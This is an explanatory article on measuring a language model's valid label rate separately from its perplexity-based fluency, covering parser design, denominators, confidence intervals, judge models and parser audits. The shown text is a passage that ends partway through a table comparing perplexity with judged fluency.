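# Measuring whether a language model still follows a required label format, separately from its fluency

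## What do a label-format score and a fluency score each measure?

The valid label rate is the share of a language model's answers that match a label the prompt allows, such as "positive" or "negative". It measures whether the model follows the required format, so a wrong answer still counts if it is an allowed label. Some researchers also report perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and serves as a rough score for fluency. The two scores are most useful together when someone has changed a model, for instance by switching off some of its internal features, compressing it or training it further, and wants to know what the change damaged.

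### Classification by writing text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce text, software runs the model on a prompt, picks a token using the resulting probabilities (either the most likely one or a weighted random draw), adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until it picks a special stop token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that models answer questions and follow instructions through this same token prediction.

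A language model can write any string, whereas a conventional classifier can only return one of a fixed set of classes. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, where they turned classification into a writing task. Their model received two sentences and had to write "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", depending on how the first related to the second. They counted any other output, such as "hamburger", as wrong, but reported that none of their trained models ever produced one. This is probably because those models had been trained further on labelled examples of the tasks. A model that is only given a prompt has not had that training.

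The model's instructions now usually come from the prompt alone. The prompt describes the task, names the label set (the fixed list of allowed answers) and supplies the item to classify. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, a study of demographic bias, Shan and Mueller (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 models eight names at a time and told them to label each name Male or Female, write one name and label per line, and add no other text. The output is still only a string, so a parser must read a label out of it or mark the answer invalid before a scoring program can compare the label with the correct one. The parser may be a simple rule, a program or a second model.

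Rank classification, an older method, needs no parser. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the allowed labels, such as "yes" and "no", and takes the most probable label as the answer. The answer is always an allowed label, so the method doesn't measure whether the model would have followed the format unaided. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted another weakness: a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves less for the word "yes" itself. They therefore ended their classification prompts with the word OPTIONS and a list of the classes.

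### Pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model learns to write fluently largely in pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the training software adjusts the model's weights based on its errors. This teaches the model grammar and many facts, but does little to teach it to do what a prompt asks.

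Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early GPT models. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model produced "The small dog crossed the road." Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Both outputs are good English and believable continuations of the prompt, but neither follows the instruction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions.

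Instruction tuning addresses this gap. Developers continue training the model on pairs of instructions and responses, and it learns to predict the response tokens given the instruction. One pair in Jurafsky and Martin asks whether the sentiment of "The show was a big disappointment" is positive, negative or neutral, and the response is the single word "Negative". From many such pairs across many tasks, a model can pick up a general habit of answering in the requested form, even on tasks the training never covered. When Wei and colleagues kept the same fine-tuning tasks but removed the natural-language instructions, the model did substantially worse on new tasks.

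Two further results suggest that models acquire fluency and instruction following separately. Ouyang and colleagues tuned models on human-written demonstrations and then on human rankings of outputs. The tuned models followed explicit constraints in the prompt more reliably, and human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has 175 billion. Instruction tuning can also use far less data than pretraining. The pretraining corpus for the model of Wei and colleagues had 2.49 trillion tokens, while their batch size and step count imply about 250 million tokens of instruction tuning, roughly one ten-thousandth as many. These token counts don't show whether a damaged model would lose instruction following before fluency, which has to be tested by experiment.

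Some later training targets the format directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response and rewards the model for those that pass. Jurafsky and Martin give an example prompt that requires one of three exact phrases: "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." This check covers only the form of the response, not whether the answer is right. Developers are in effect using a valid label test as a training signal.

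### The valid label rate

The basic formula is a simple proportion:

$$\text{valid label rate} = \frac{\text{answers from which the parser reads one allowed label}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Papers define and name the label-format score differently. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), a study of how models recognise human values in text, uses an "output-validity rate", the fraction of items for which the model's first choice is an admissible label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts an output as valid if the evaluator can extract one label from the set no, low, medium and high. In Shan and Mueller's study, each output holds several name-and-label pairs, so they calculate the share of valid pairs in each output, then average over outputs. Both the strictness of the parser and the choice of denominator can change the score.

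An answer can fail in different ways. It may give an out-of-set label, meaning a category that the prompt didn't offer, such as "neutral" where only "positive" and "negative" are allowed. It may also contain no label at all. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models classified security threats under STRIDE, a standard scheme of six threat categories. Some outputs described the threat or explained the scheme without choosing a category. Others gave two inconsistent classifications, were blank, stopped halfway or contained only symbols. A single rate combines all of these failures, although an articulate explanation with no category and a row of symbols point to very different faults in the model.

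The formula tests only whether a label belongs to the expected set, not whether the label is correct. "Male" counts as valid even beside a name that Shan and Mueller's dataset lists as female, so their term for the rate, a measure of "semantic correctness", overstates what it measures.

### Perplexity

Perplexity starts from the probabilities that a language model gives to the successive tokens of a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

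$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Equivalently, one can multiply the token probabilities, take the $N$th root and invert the result. The root corrects for length, since the product is tiny for any long text. A lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict.

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates perplexity with a language of three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third at every step has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text, equivalent to an even choice among three words each time. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is only 1.89, because it gave a high probability to four of the five words.

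Perplexity is linked to fluency because disordered text is usually hard to predict. A good language model gives an ordinary English sentence a much higher probability than the same words in a jumble, so the jumble has the higher perplexity. But predictable text isn't always good. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities in the sample. Perplexity also depends on whose text is scored and which model supplies the probabilities. Held-out perplexity uses the tested model's probabilities for human writing, while output perplexity uses a separate model's probabilities for the tested model's answers. The formula doesn't refer to a label set in either case.

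### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Neither score shows whether the model can do the task. To measure that, evaluators compare its labels with correct ones, usually supplied by people. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, but studies handle invalid answers differently. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* counts every invalid output as wrong, which gives what may be called strict accuracy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves invalid outputs out of its agreement scores and reports the valid rate alongside, since a high score means little if the parser could use few of the model's answers.

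The remaining measures look at one label at a time. Take "positive". Precision is the share of the model's "positive" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly positive items that the model labelled "positive". A model that answers "positive" to everything has perfect recall and poor precision. F1 combines the two in a way that stays close to the lower one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

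Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for all the labels, so a rare label weighs as much as a common one.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose we prompt a model to label the sentiment of a film review, answering only "positive" or "negative". Our parser is lenient and accepts any answer that contains exactly one of the two words. Here are four invented reviews with the model's answers.

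| Review | Correct label | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would watch it again tomorrow. | positive | positive | valid, correct |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | positive | valid, wrong |
| The ending is beautiful. | positive | I cried twice. | invalid |
| Dull from start to finish. | negative | negative ) of ; | valid, correct |

Three of the four answers are valid, so the validity rate is 75%. Two of the four are correct, so strict accuracy is 50%. Accuracy among the valid answers alone is 67%. For "positive", precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. For "negative", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.58.

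The third answer, "I cried twice.", continues the review as a person might have written it. Suppose a separate scoring model gives its four tokens (three words and a full stop) probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 10. The fourth answer is a label surrounded by garbled text. If its four tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the product is 0.00000001 and the perplexity is 100. The garbled answer does better on the valid label rate, even though its perplexity is ten times worse.

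Scaled up, the disagreement becomes serious. A model that always answered in the manner of "I cried twice." would have a valid label rate of zero and an excellent perplexity. Anyone who looked only at perplexity would pass it as healthy, though it would be useless as a classifier. A model that always wrapped a label in debris would have a valid label rate of 100%, and only its perplexity would raise the alarm. (A stricter parser, one that accepted the bare label and nothing else, would reject the debris too and so hide the difference between the two models.)

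The second answer in the table, "Positive", has a fault that neither score detects. It is fluent and an allowed label, but it is the wrong verdict. The third answer, "I cried twice.", doesn't show whether the model can tell a good review from a bad one. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which a model can clearly do the task but may not be following the instruction. The paper's test gives a model the same input under two instructions, one for the usual task and one for a clearly defined alternative. If the model still produces the usual correct answer under the alternative instruction, it can do the task but has not followed the alternative instruction.

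When someone alters a model, the useful comparison is between its scores before and after the change on the same prompts. If the valid label rate falls while perplexity holds steady, this suggests that the model has become worse at following the format instruction. If perplexity rises while the valid label rate holds steady, this suggests that the model has become less fluent. If both hold steady but accuracy drops, the model may have lost knowledge of the task. Real cases are seldom this clear, because a change can cause several of these problems at once. For example, a model that can no longer produce coherent language will also stop producing labels.

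## How is the share of valid labels computed, and how much depends on the parser?

To compute a valid label rate, the evaluator fixes the label set, normalises each answer, extracts a candidate label, checks whether the candidate belongs to the set, and aggregates the results into one figure. Every step involves choices, and some of them can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the model's answers stay the same.

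### From an answer to a label

Fixing the label set means deciding which strings count as which label, such as whether "M" or "man" counts as Male when the prompt asks for Male or Female. It is best to decide this before reading any outputs, because a list of variants based on one model's answers will suit that model and may penalise the next.

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, typically by converting the answer to lower case and stripping stray spaces and punctuation, so that "MALE." and "Male" both become "male". But if the labels are the letters A to D, lower-casing makes the label "A" identical to the English article, and "a hard question" then seems to contain an answer.

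To extract a candidate label, the program may take whatever follows a marker such as "Answer:", or it may search the whole answer for an allowed label. A search has to match whole words, since "female" contains "male". The program then checks whether the candidate is in the label set. It can extract "unknown" from "Answer: unknown", but the answer is invalid because "unknown" isn't in the set. The extraction rate can therefore be much higher than the valid label rate.

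*An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple parser that splits each answer option into parts, so "3. sometimes" becomes "3" and "sometimes". It lower-cases the model's response, removes punctuation and looks for each part as a whole word. An option scores higher the more of its parts appear, and the parser picks the option with the highest score. If nothing matches, or two options tie, it marks the response invalid. With the options "1. never" and "3. sometimes", the response "sometimes 3" is valid because it contains both parts of the second option, while "1. sometimes" is invalid because it contains half of each option and they tie.

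### Kinds of invalid output

The table lists invented answers to a prompt that allows only "positive" or "negative", and gives a mistake a simple parser could make on each kind of answer.

| Kind of failure | Example | Possible parser mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | (no text) | The program drops the item instead of counting it |
| Refusal | I can't say whether this is positive. | It finds the word "positive" and accepts it |
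| Several labels | Positive, or perhaps negative. | It takes the first label |
| Out-of-set label | Neutral. | It maps the answer to the nearest allowed label |
| Unrecognised variant | Favourable. | It rejects a clear answer |
| Contradicted label | Negative. The reviewer loved every scene. | It ignores the explanation |
| Cut-off answer | The acting is positive proof that | It accepts a word from an unfinished sentence |

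Two of these don't fit neatly under "invalid". An unrecognised variant has a clear meaning, so rejecting it is a parser error unless the prompt demanded the exact word. A contradicted label usually counts as valid because the answer contains exactly one allowed label. The contradiction makes the answer's meaning doubtful, but a membership test doesn't check meaning.

Human readers need rules for these cases too. Stroligo and colleagues asked annotators to assign each response to one answer option or mark it invalid. The five options ran from "1. never or seldom" to "5. very often", with no words beside 2 and 4. The annotators accepted "seldom" alone, since it could refer to only one option. They rejected "often", which could mean 4 or 5, and "4. very often", where the number and the words belong to different options. They also rejected paraphrases that named no option. The researchers admit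 that some decisions were debatable, such as whether a bare "(3)" matches "3. sometimes".

The evaluator's settings often cause cut-off answers. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) limited reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, to 1,024 tokens, and accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. A model that runs out of tokens before it finishes its working cannot give a label, so evaluators should record which outputs hit the limit and count them separately.

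### What to divide by

Some prompts ask for several labels at once, such as Shan and Mueller's, which listed eight names. Suppose the model writes only six lines, five with an allowed label and a sixth that reads "Sam: Unknown". The program parses six pairs of name and label, so the valid share is 5/6 (83%) of parsed pairs but 5/8 (62.5%) of requested items.

The share of valid labels among parsed pairs describes the lines the model wrote, while the share among requested items describes how much of the requested work came back usable. The two can differ widely. A damaged model that is asked to label eight items, writes one valid line and stops would score 100% on parsed pairs and 12.5% on requested items. Shan and Mueller divide by parsed pairs.

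Extra lines can push the share above 100%. If the prompt lists eight names and the model invents two more and labels all ten, a program that counts every labeled line reports 10/8, or 125%. The program should match each line to a requested name and count each name once. A name that appears twice with different labels is invalid.

The evaluator must then combine the results from different prompts. Say we have three prompts of eight names each. The model writes eight lines for the first, all valid; two lines for the second, one of them valid; and nothing for the third.

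| Calculation | Valid label rate |
|---|---|
| Pool all parsed pairs (9 of 10) | 90% |
| Average the prompts' rates, leaving out the empty one | 75% |
| Average the prompts' rates, counting the empty one as zero | 50% |
| Pool all requested items (9 of 24) | 37.5% |

Pooling parsed pairs gives more weight to prompts where the model wrote more, which tend to be the ones where it behaved well. Averaging the rates for each prompt weights prompts equally, but an empty output has a rate of 0/0, and leaving it out removes the worst failure from the score. Dividing the number of valid labels by the number of requested items avoids both problems, and when every prompt requests the same number of items, pooling and averaging give the same result. This is the safest main figure for testing whether a model still follows instructions. The parsed-pair rate is also useful because the gap between the two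 shows how much the model left out.

### A confidence interval for the rate

A rate from a limited sample is an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate and works well near 0% and 100%, where valid label rates often lie. For an observed rate $p$ from $n$ answers it is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 190 of 200 answers are valid, the observed rate is 95% and the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. A drop from 95% to 93% after an edit to the model would therefore be weak evidence of damage at this sample size. If all 200 are valid, the interval runs from 98.1% to 100%. The simpler textbook formula, $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, would give a range of zero width here, as though 200 successes had ruled out any failure.

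The Wilson formula assumes that answers fail independently. This is reasonable for 200 separate prompts, but not for 25 prompts with eight names each, where a single refusal makes eight labels invalid. In that case the evaluator can bootstrap the confidence interval by drawing 25 whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the rate, and repeating both steps about a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

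### When the parser is at fault

A parser can make three kinds of mistake. It can reject an answer that contains an allowed label, which lowers the valid label rate. It can accept an answer that contains no allowed label, which raises the rate. It can also extract the wrong label from a correct answer, which lowers accuracy without changing the valid label rate, so the model appears to lack knowledge.

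Misreading answers can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Its first extraction rule, taken from a widely used public script, deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French answer "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. It also handled Bengali numerals badly. Changing only the rule raised GPT-5's accuracy in French from 80.0% to 90.0%, and that of Google's Gemma 3 27B in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%. These answers were numbers rather than labels from a fixed set, but the same problem can affect any label that has more than one written form.

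BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, had wrongful rejections on a similar scale. For *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), its developers tested 15 open-weight models in English and Korean, and told them to put the final answer inside a LaTeX box, a piece of mathematical markup. Extraction failed for 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's answers in Korean and 13.33% in English. The developers then improved their Korean rules, which look for phrases such as "the correct answer is B" when there is no box, and rescored every response.

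| Model | Korean extraction failures before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.99% | 1.14% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 66.77% | 14.81% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.64% | 9.28% |

In another table in the same paper, 43.40% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean answers neither contain a box nor match the fallback rules. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 1.14%, but the higher figure may come from an earlier version of the rules. If so, the extraction rate for the same set of answers is about 2%, 57% or 99%, depending on which of three parsers is used.

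It makes sense to report both rates because they measure different things. The strict parser measures how often the model followed the instruction to box its answer, which Gemma-3-4B almost never did in Korean. The lenient parser measures how often a program could extract an answer at all, which was 99% of the time. With only the strict rate, a reader might have concluded that the model could barely answer multiple-choice questions in Korean.

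The new rules hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.99, where 1 means identical. The main exception was Gemma-3-4B. A ranking of many models can thus stay nearly the same even when a parser fault makes one model's score meaningless, so a stable ranking is little assurance for someone studying that model before and after an edit.

### Parse failures across 36 models

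The most detailed tables of parse failures come from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They ran 36 open-weight models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. The model could reason first, but each prompt told it to end with "Final answer: X". The software always chose the most likely next token and stopped after 2,048 tokens. A pattern rule then captured whatever text followed "Final answer:". The failure rate is the share of outputs in which the rule captured nothing.

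The table shows some of the results. ARC-Challenge and GPQA are multiple-choice science tests, at school and graduate level respectively. GSM8K contains school math word problems, MATH contains competition math problems, and both require the model to write its own answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 98.4% | 97.8% | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 83.0% | 6.3% | 54.1% |
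| Llama-3 8B | 0.1% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 7.4% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3% | 51.1% | 1.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Larger models generally failed less often, but every model's failure rate varied by task, so evaluators can't assume that a format-following result on one benchmark will carry over to another. Llama-3 70B never failed on ARC-Challenge but failed on 92.1% of MATH, far more than the much smaller Llama-3 8B. EuroLLM 1.7B failed on almost all of ARC-Challenge but on only 6.3% of GSM8K.

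The token limit can't be the main cause of Llama-3 70B's parse failures on MATH, although hard problems do need long working. The researchers had a separate model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, judge whether each output was correct, and they calculated how much accuracy the pattern rule lost through parse failures. For Llama-3 70B on MATH, the loss was 71.5 percentage points, so more than three quarters of its unparsed outputs contained a correct answer, presumably with a different phrase in front of it. For SmolLM-2 135M, whose outputs failed to parse on 68.2% of MATH, the loss was only 1.7 points because nearly all of its unparsed answers were wrong, so a high parse failure rate alone doesn't show whether a model can solve the problems.

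These tables also don't show a second problem. The rule captured any text after the marker, so an answer could parse successfully and still fail the comparison with the correct answer. In one example, Falcon-3 7B solved a problem correctly and wrote "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a LaTeX box. The rule captured the markup along with the number, so the comparison with a plain 45 failed. The parse rate doesn't count such failures. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen-3 32B had a parse rate near 100% and lost an average of 0.5 points of accuracy to parse failures, but it lost 23.3 points to failed comparisons and fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models.

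### Exact match, pattern rules or a second model

Exact match accepts an answer only if the whole string is an allowed label. It almost never accepts an invalid answer, anyone can reproduce it, and it suits an instruction to write only the label. However, it also rejects "The answer is Female", so it measures whether the model followed the format exactly and gives little information about whether the model chose a label.

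Pattern rules can recover such answers but may misread others. If a model restates the options before it answers, the response contains several letters, and a loosely written rule may extract the wrong one. Srivastava and colleagues rank their rules by reliability: first a boxed answer, then phrases such as "The answer is", then code blocks and other formatting, and finally guesses specific to the task. They also check that the extracted value doesn't just repeat the input. They developed the rules from more than 5,000 responses and report a 98.7% success rate.

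Simple rules can match responses to answer options more accurately than trained classifiers. Stroligo and colleagues compared their word-matching parser with several versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, that they had trained for this task. They used human-labelled responses to a psychological questionnaire, ARC, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options. The rules assigned 96%, 90% and 74% of responses correctly, respectively, while the best RoBERTa scores in the main comparison were 90%, 88% and 65%.

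Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a classifier is unusable for measuring validity. Three of the trained classifiers marked no responses invalid on ARC or MMLU-Pro. Using them on MMLU-Pro would have given a valid label rate of 100%, whereas the human annotators found 78%.

That 78% is also difficult to interpret. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave no invalid responses on the questionnaire or on ARC, but 36% of its MMLU-Pro responses were invalid, the highest share of the five models tested there. The questionnaire and ARC prompts included an instruction to use only the options provided, while the MMLU-Pro prompt gave the question and options without that instruction. A low share of valid responses on MMLU-Pro may therefore reflect the vague prompt more than a failure to follow instructions.

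A second language model can handle paraphrases and unusual layouts that no list of rules covers, though some models do this far better than others. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often different methods matched their reference verdicts on whether an answer was correct. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the pattern rule matched 88.1% of the time, Qwen-3 14B as judge 98.6%, and Qwen-3 0.6B only 50.2%. Stroligo and colleagues point out that the judge's own output also needs parsing.

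The more serious danger is that the second model answers the question itself. The reply "I cried twice.", given to a film review in the previous section, contains no label. A second model that sees the review, the reply and the two allowed labels can easily work out that the review is positive and return "positive". The tested model then gets credit for a label it never gave. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses this effect deliberately. A second model received the same document as the first, together with the first model's answers, and corrected any errors. Its values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, against 73.3% for the first model. That gain is useful in document processing, but an evaluation that scored the corrected values would wrongly credit the first model with the extra 7.2 points.

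Withholding the question can help keep a model used as a parser from choosing a label itself. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their own small judge without the question, its agreement on multiple-choice tests fell only from 97.7% to 97.3%. That judge still received the correct answer, which it needed for scoring. A parser that only measures validity should receive just the label set and the model's answer, and it should be able to return "none". The evaluator can then test it on answers that hint at a label without giving one. If it returns "positive" for "I cried twice.", it is inferring a label that the answer doesn't state.

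Many evaluators apply rules first and call a second model only when the rules find nothing. This uses fewer model calls, but it doesn't correct answers that the rules extract wrongly, because those are not passed to the second model. In the same study, the combination raised agreement on multiple-choice tests from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% for the judge alone.

### Auditing a parser

Labeling a sample of answers by hand shows how much a parser distorts the rate. Annotators should see the label set and the model's answer, but not the parser's result or the correct label, and should record either one allowed label or "none".

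Published audits often check only for answers that the software wrongly rejected. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a researcher reviewed answers that the software had scored as wrong or had failed to extract. The researcher disagreed with the software on 17 of 1,280 items (1.3%), and the highest rate on any benchmark was 4.0%, on TruthfulQA. BenchHub's developers inspected 160 of the Korean answers that still failed after the new rules and found only two with a valid answer. If those 160 are treated as a simple random sample, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 4.4%. Both results suggest that wrongful rejections are rare. Neither audit would reveal an answer that the software had wrongly accepted and happened to score as correct, and looser extraction rules make such errors more likely.

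A better design samples from both piles. Suppose a parser accepts 9,000 of 10,000 answers and rejects 1,000, and annotators read 100 from each. Two of the accepted answers turn out to contain no single allowed label, and 30 of the rejected ones do contain one. If $a$ is the share the parser accepts, $e_a$ the error rate among accepted answers and $e_r$ the error rate among rejected ones, then

$$\text{corrected rate} = a(1-e_a) + (1-a)e_r = 0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.912$$

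The corrected rate, 91.2%, is close to the parser's 90% because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The accepted answers should get the larger sample, even though their error rate is lower, because the number of errors among them is less certain. By the Wilson interval, two errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with about 50 to 630 bad answers among the 9,000 accepted, while 30 errors in 100 are compatible with about 220 to 400 good answers among the 1,000 rejected.

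Annotators should also note when the parser extracted the wrong allowed label, since this error affects accuracy but not this formula's result. Two people should label each answer independently because people also misread answers. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined 80 disagreements between human annotators and their judge model, they attributed 19% to human reading errors and 17% to the model's. Disagreements between annotators should stay in the results as a separate category. Stroligo and colleagues discarded responses on which their annotators disagreed, which removed 10 of 1,078 questionnaire responses but 126 of roughly 600 MMLU-Pro responses. The discarded responses were probably the hardest to parse, so the parsers would likely have scored lower on the full set.

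The sample should cover each model, language and type of prompt, because parser errors cluster. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, describes such a comparison. Annotators judged 100 answers per dataset from each of three models, 1,200 in all. The researchers correlated these judgements with those of a pattern rule and a judge model, and used the results to justify relying on the judge model.

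For an edited model, the audit has to cover outputs from before and after the edit. If the original model writes "Male" and the edited one writes "This is a man's name", a parser tuned on the original will record a sharp drop in valid labels. Someone reading the answers would see that the edited model still sorts the names correctly but no longer uses the required word.

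## Which perplexity is compared with it, and does it measure fluency?

Researchers use "perplexity" for three quantities: held-out perplexity, output perplexity, and the tested model's perplexity on its own answers. The formula is the same for all three, but a rise means something different in each.

| Quantity | Who wrote the text | Source of the probabilities | What a rise means |
|---|---|---|---|
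| Held-out perplexity | People | Tested model | The model predicts human writing less well |
| Output perplexity | Tested model | Separate scoring model | The scoring model finds the answers less predictable |
| Perplexity on its own answers | Tested model | Tested model | The model is less certain of what it writes |

Held-out perplexity has the clearest meaning. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split its logarithm into two parts. Write $P$ for human text, $M$ for the tested model and $L$ for the number of tokens in a text. Then, on average,

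$$\ln(\text{held-out perplexity}) = \frac{H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)}{L}$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the unpredictability of human writing. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$ is how much worse the model's probabilities predict that writing than the true ones would. Editing the model can't change $H(P)$, so if held-out perplexity rises after an edit, the model's predictions have moved away from human writing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Open CDLM* (2026) that the comparison needs the same texts, tokenization and preceding context. A rise doesn't show which ability suffered, because factual knowledge helps a model predict text just as grammar does. It also doesn't show how the model would answer a prompt, because the model writes nothing during the test.

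With $S$ for the scoring model, the logarithm of output perplexity splits in the same way:

$$\ln(\text{output perplexity}) = \frac{H(M) + D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,S)}{L}$$

The entropy is now that of the tested model, and an edit can change it. Output perplexity may rise because the answers are garbled or more varied, or fall because they read more like ordinary prose or the model keeps writing the same thing. We can't tell which of these happened from the perplexity alone.

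If the tested model scores its own answers, $S$ equals $M$ and the divergence is zero. When those answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities, only the entropy $H(M)$ remains, so the score measures the model's confidence. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a related measure, the average entropy of a model's next-token probabilities on its own samples, and interprets a low value as a sign of a nearly deterministic model. A model that keeps repeating one word can be almost certain of each repetition, so its perplexity on its own answers may be close to 1 even though the text is useless.

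### One answer scored three ways

Suppose we ask a model to label the name Asmita as Male or Female, and it writes "Asmita - Female" and a line break. We treat this as four tokens, although a real tokenizer would probably split the name into more than one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Scoring model, answer only | Scoring model, with prompt | Tested model, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
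| Asmita | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| - | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Female | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| line break | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| **Perplexity** | **100** | **1.58** | **1.03** |

For the first column, the negative logarithms of the four probabilities are 9.21, 3.91, 4.61 and 0.69. They add up to 18.42, so

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{18.42}{4}\right) = \exp(4.605) = 100$$

The answer is the same in every column. Showing the scoring model the prompt lowers the perplexity from 100 to 1.58, because the prompt contains the name, the format and the two labels. Papers differ on whether to include the prompt. *RangeSWA* (2026), a study of text generators, includes it for one of its models and scores the text of two others without a prompt.

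Other conventions also matter more for short answers. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) does not score the first token, which has no context. This hardly affects that study's texts of 1,024 tokens, but in our example it would remove the name and reduce the perplexity from 100 to 22. The same study averages the perplexities of separate texts, whereas Jiang and colleagues compute one perplexity from the average negative log probability of all tokens in all texts. For two equally long answers with perplexities of 10 and 1,000, the first method gives 505 and the second 100.

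### Why a list of labels is a poor text to score

The name contributes half of the 18.42 in the first column and the label a quarter, even though the model only copied the name from the prompt. Output perplexity for such an answer therefore depends more on how rare the name is than on anything the model chose. This especially affects lists of names from many countries, such as those Shan and Mueller scored with GPT-2 Large.

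Comparing perplexity before and after an edit removes much of the problem, because the same names appear in both outputs and their contributions roughly cancel. This works only while the edited model still copies every name, since skipping the rare ones lowers its perplexity.

The rigid template lowers perplexity regardless of the labels, because after a few lines of "name - label", a scoring model can predict the next dash and line break almost perfectly. Shan and Mueller recognise that such lists differ from prose, and use perplexity to detect messy formatting, such as doubled dashes, rather than to judge the English. But some kinds of mess lower perplexity. Suppose the model in our example adds four more line breaks, and the scoring model gives each a probability of 0.5. The perplexity of the whole output then drops from 100 to 14.

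When an answer has only a few tokens, one unusual word can also dominate the score. Comparing single answers is therefore almost meaningless, and even an average over many answers can depend heavily on a few rare names.

### Perplexity compared with judged fluency

Ordinary prose is a fairer test, but even there output perplexity can be a poor measure of fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* examines prompting, further training and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs, as ways to make a model talk about a chosen concept, such as carrots, or to stop it writing toxic text. For the concept task, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations for each combination of concept, model and method. The language model OLMo2-32B rated each one's fluency from 0 to 2, and the researchers used the smaller OLMo2-13B to calculate perplexity.

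Across the averages for 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. Five of the continuations show why:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.47 |
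| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

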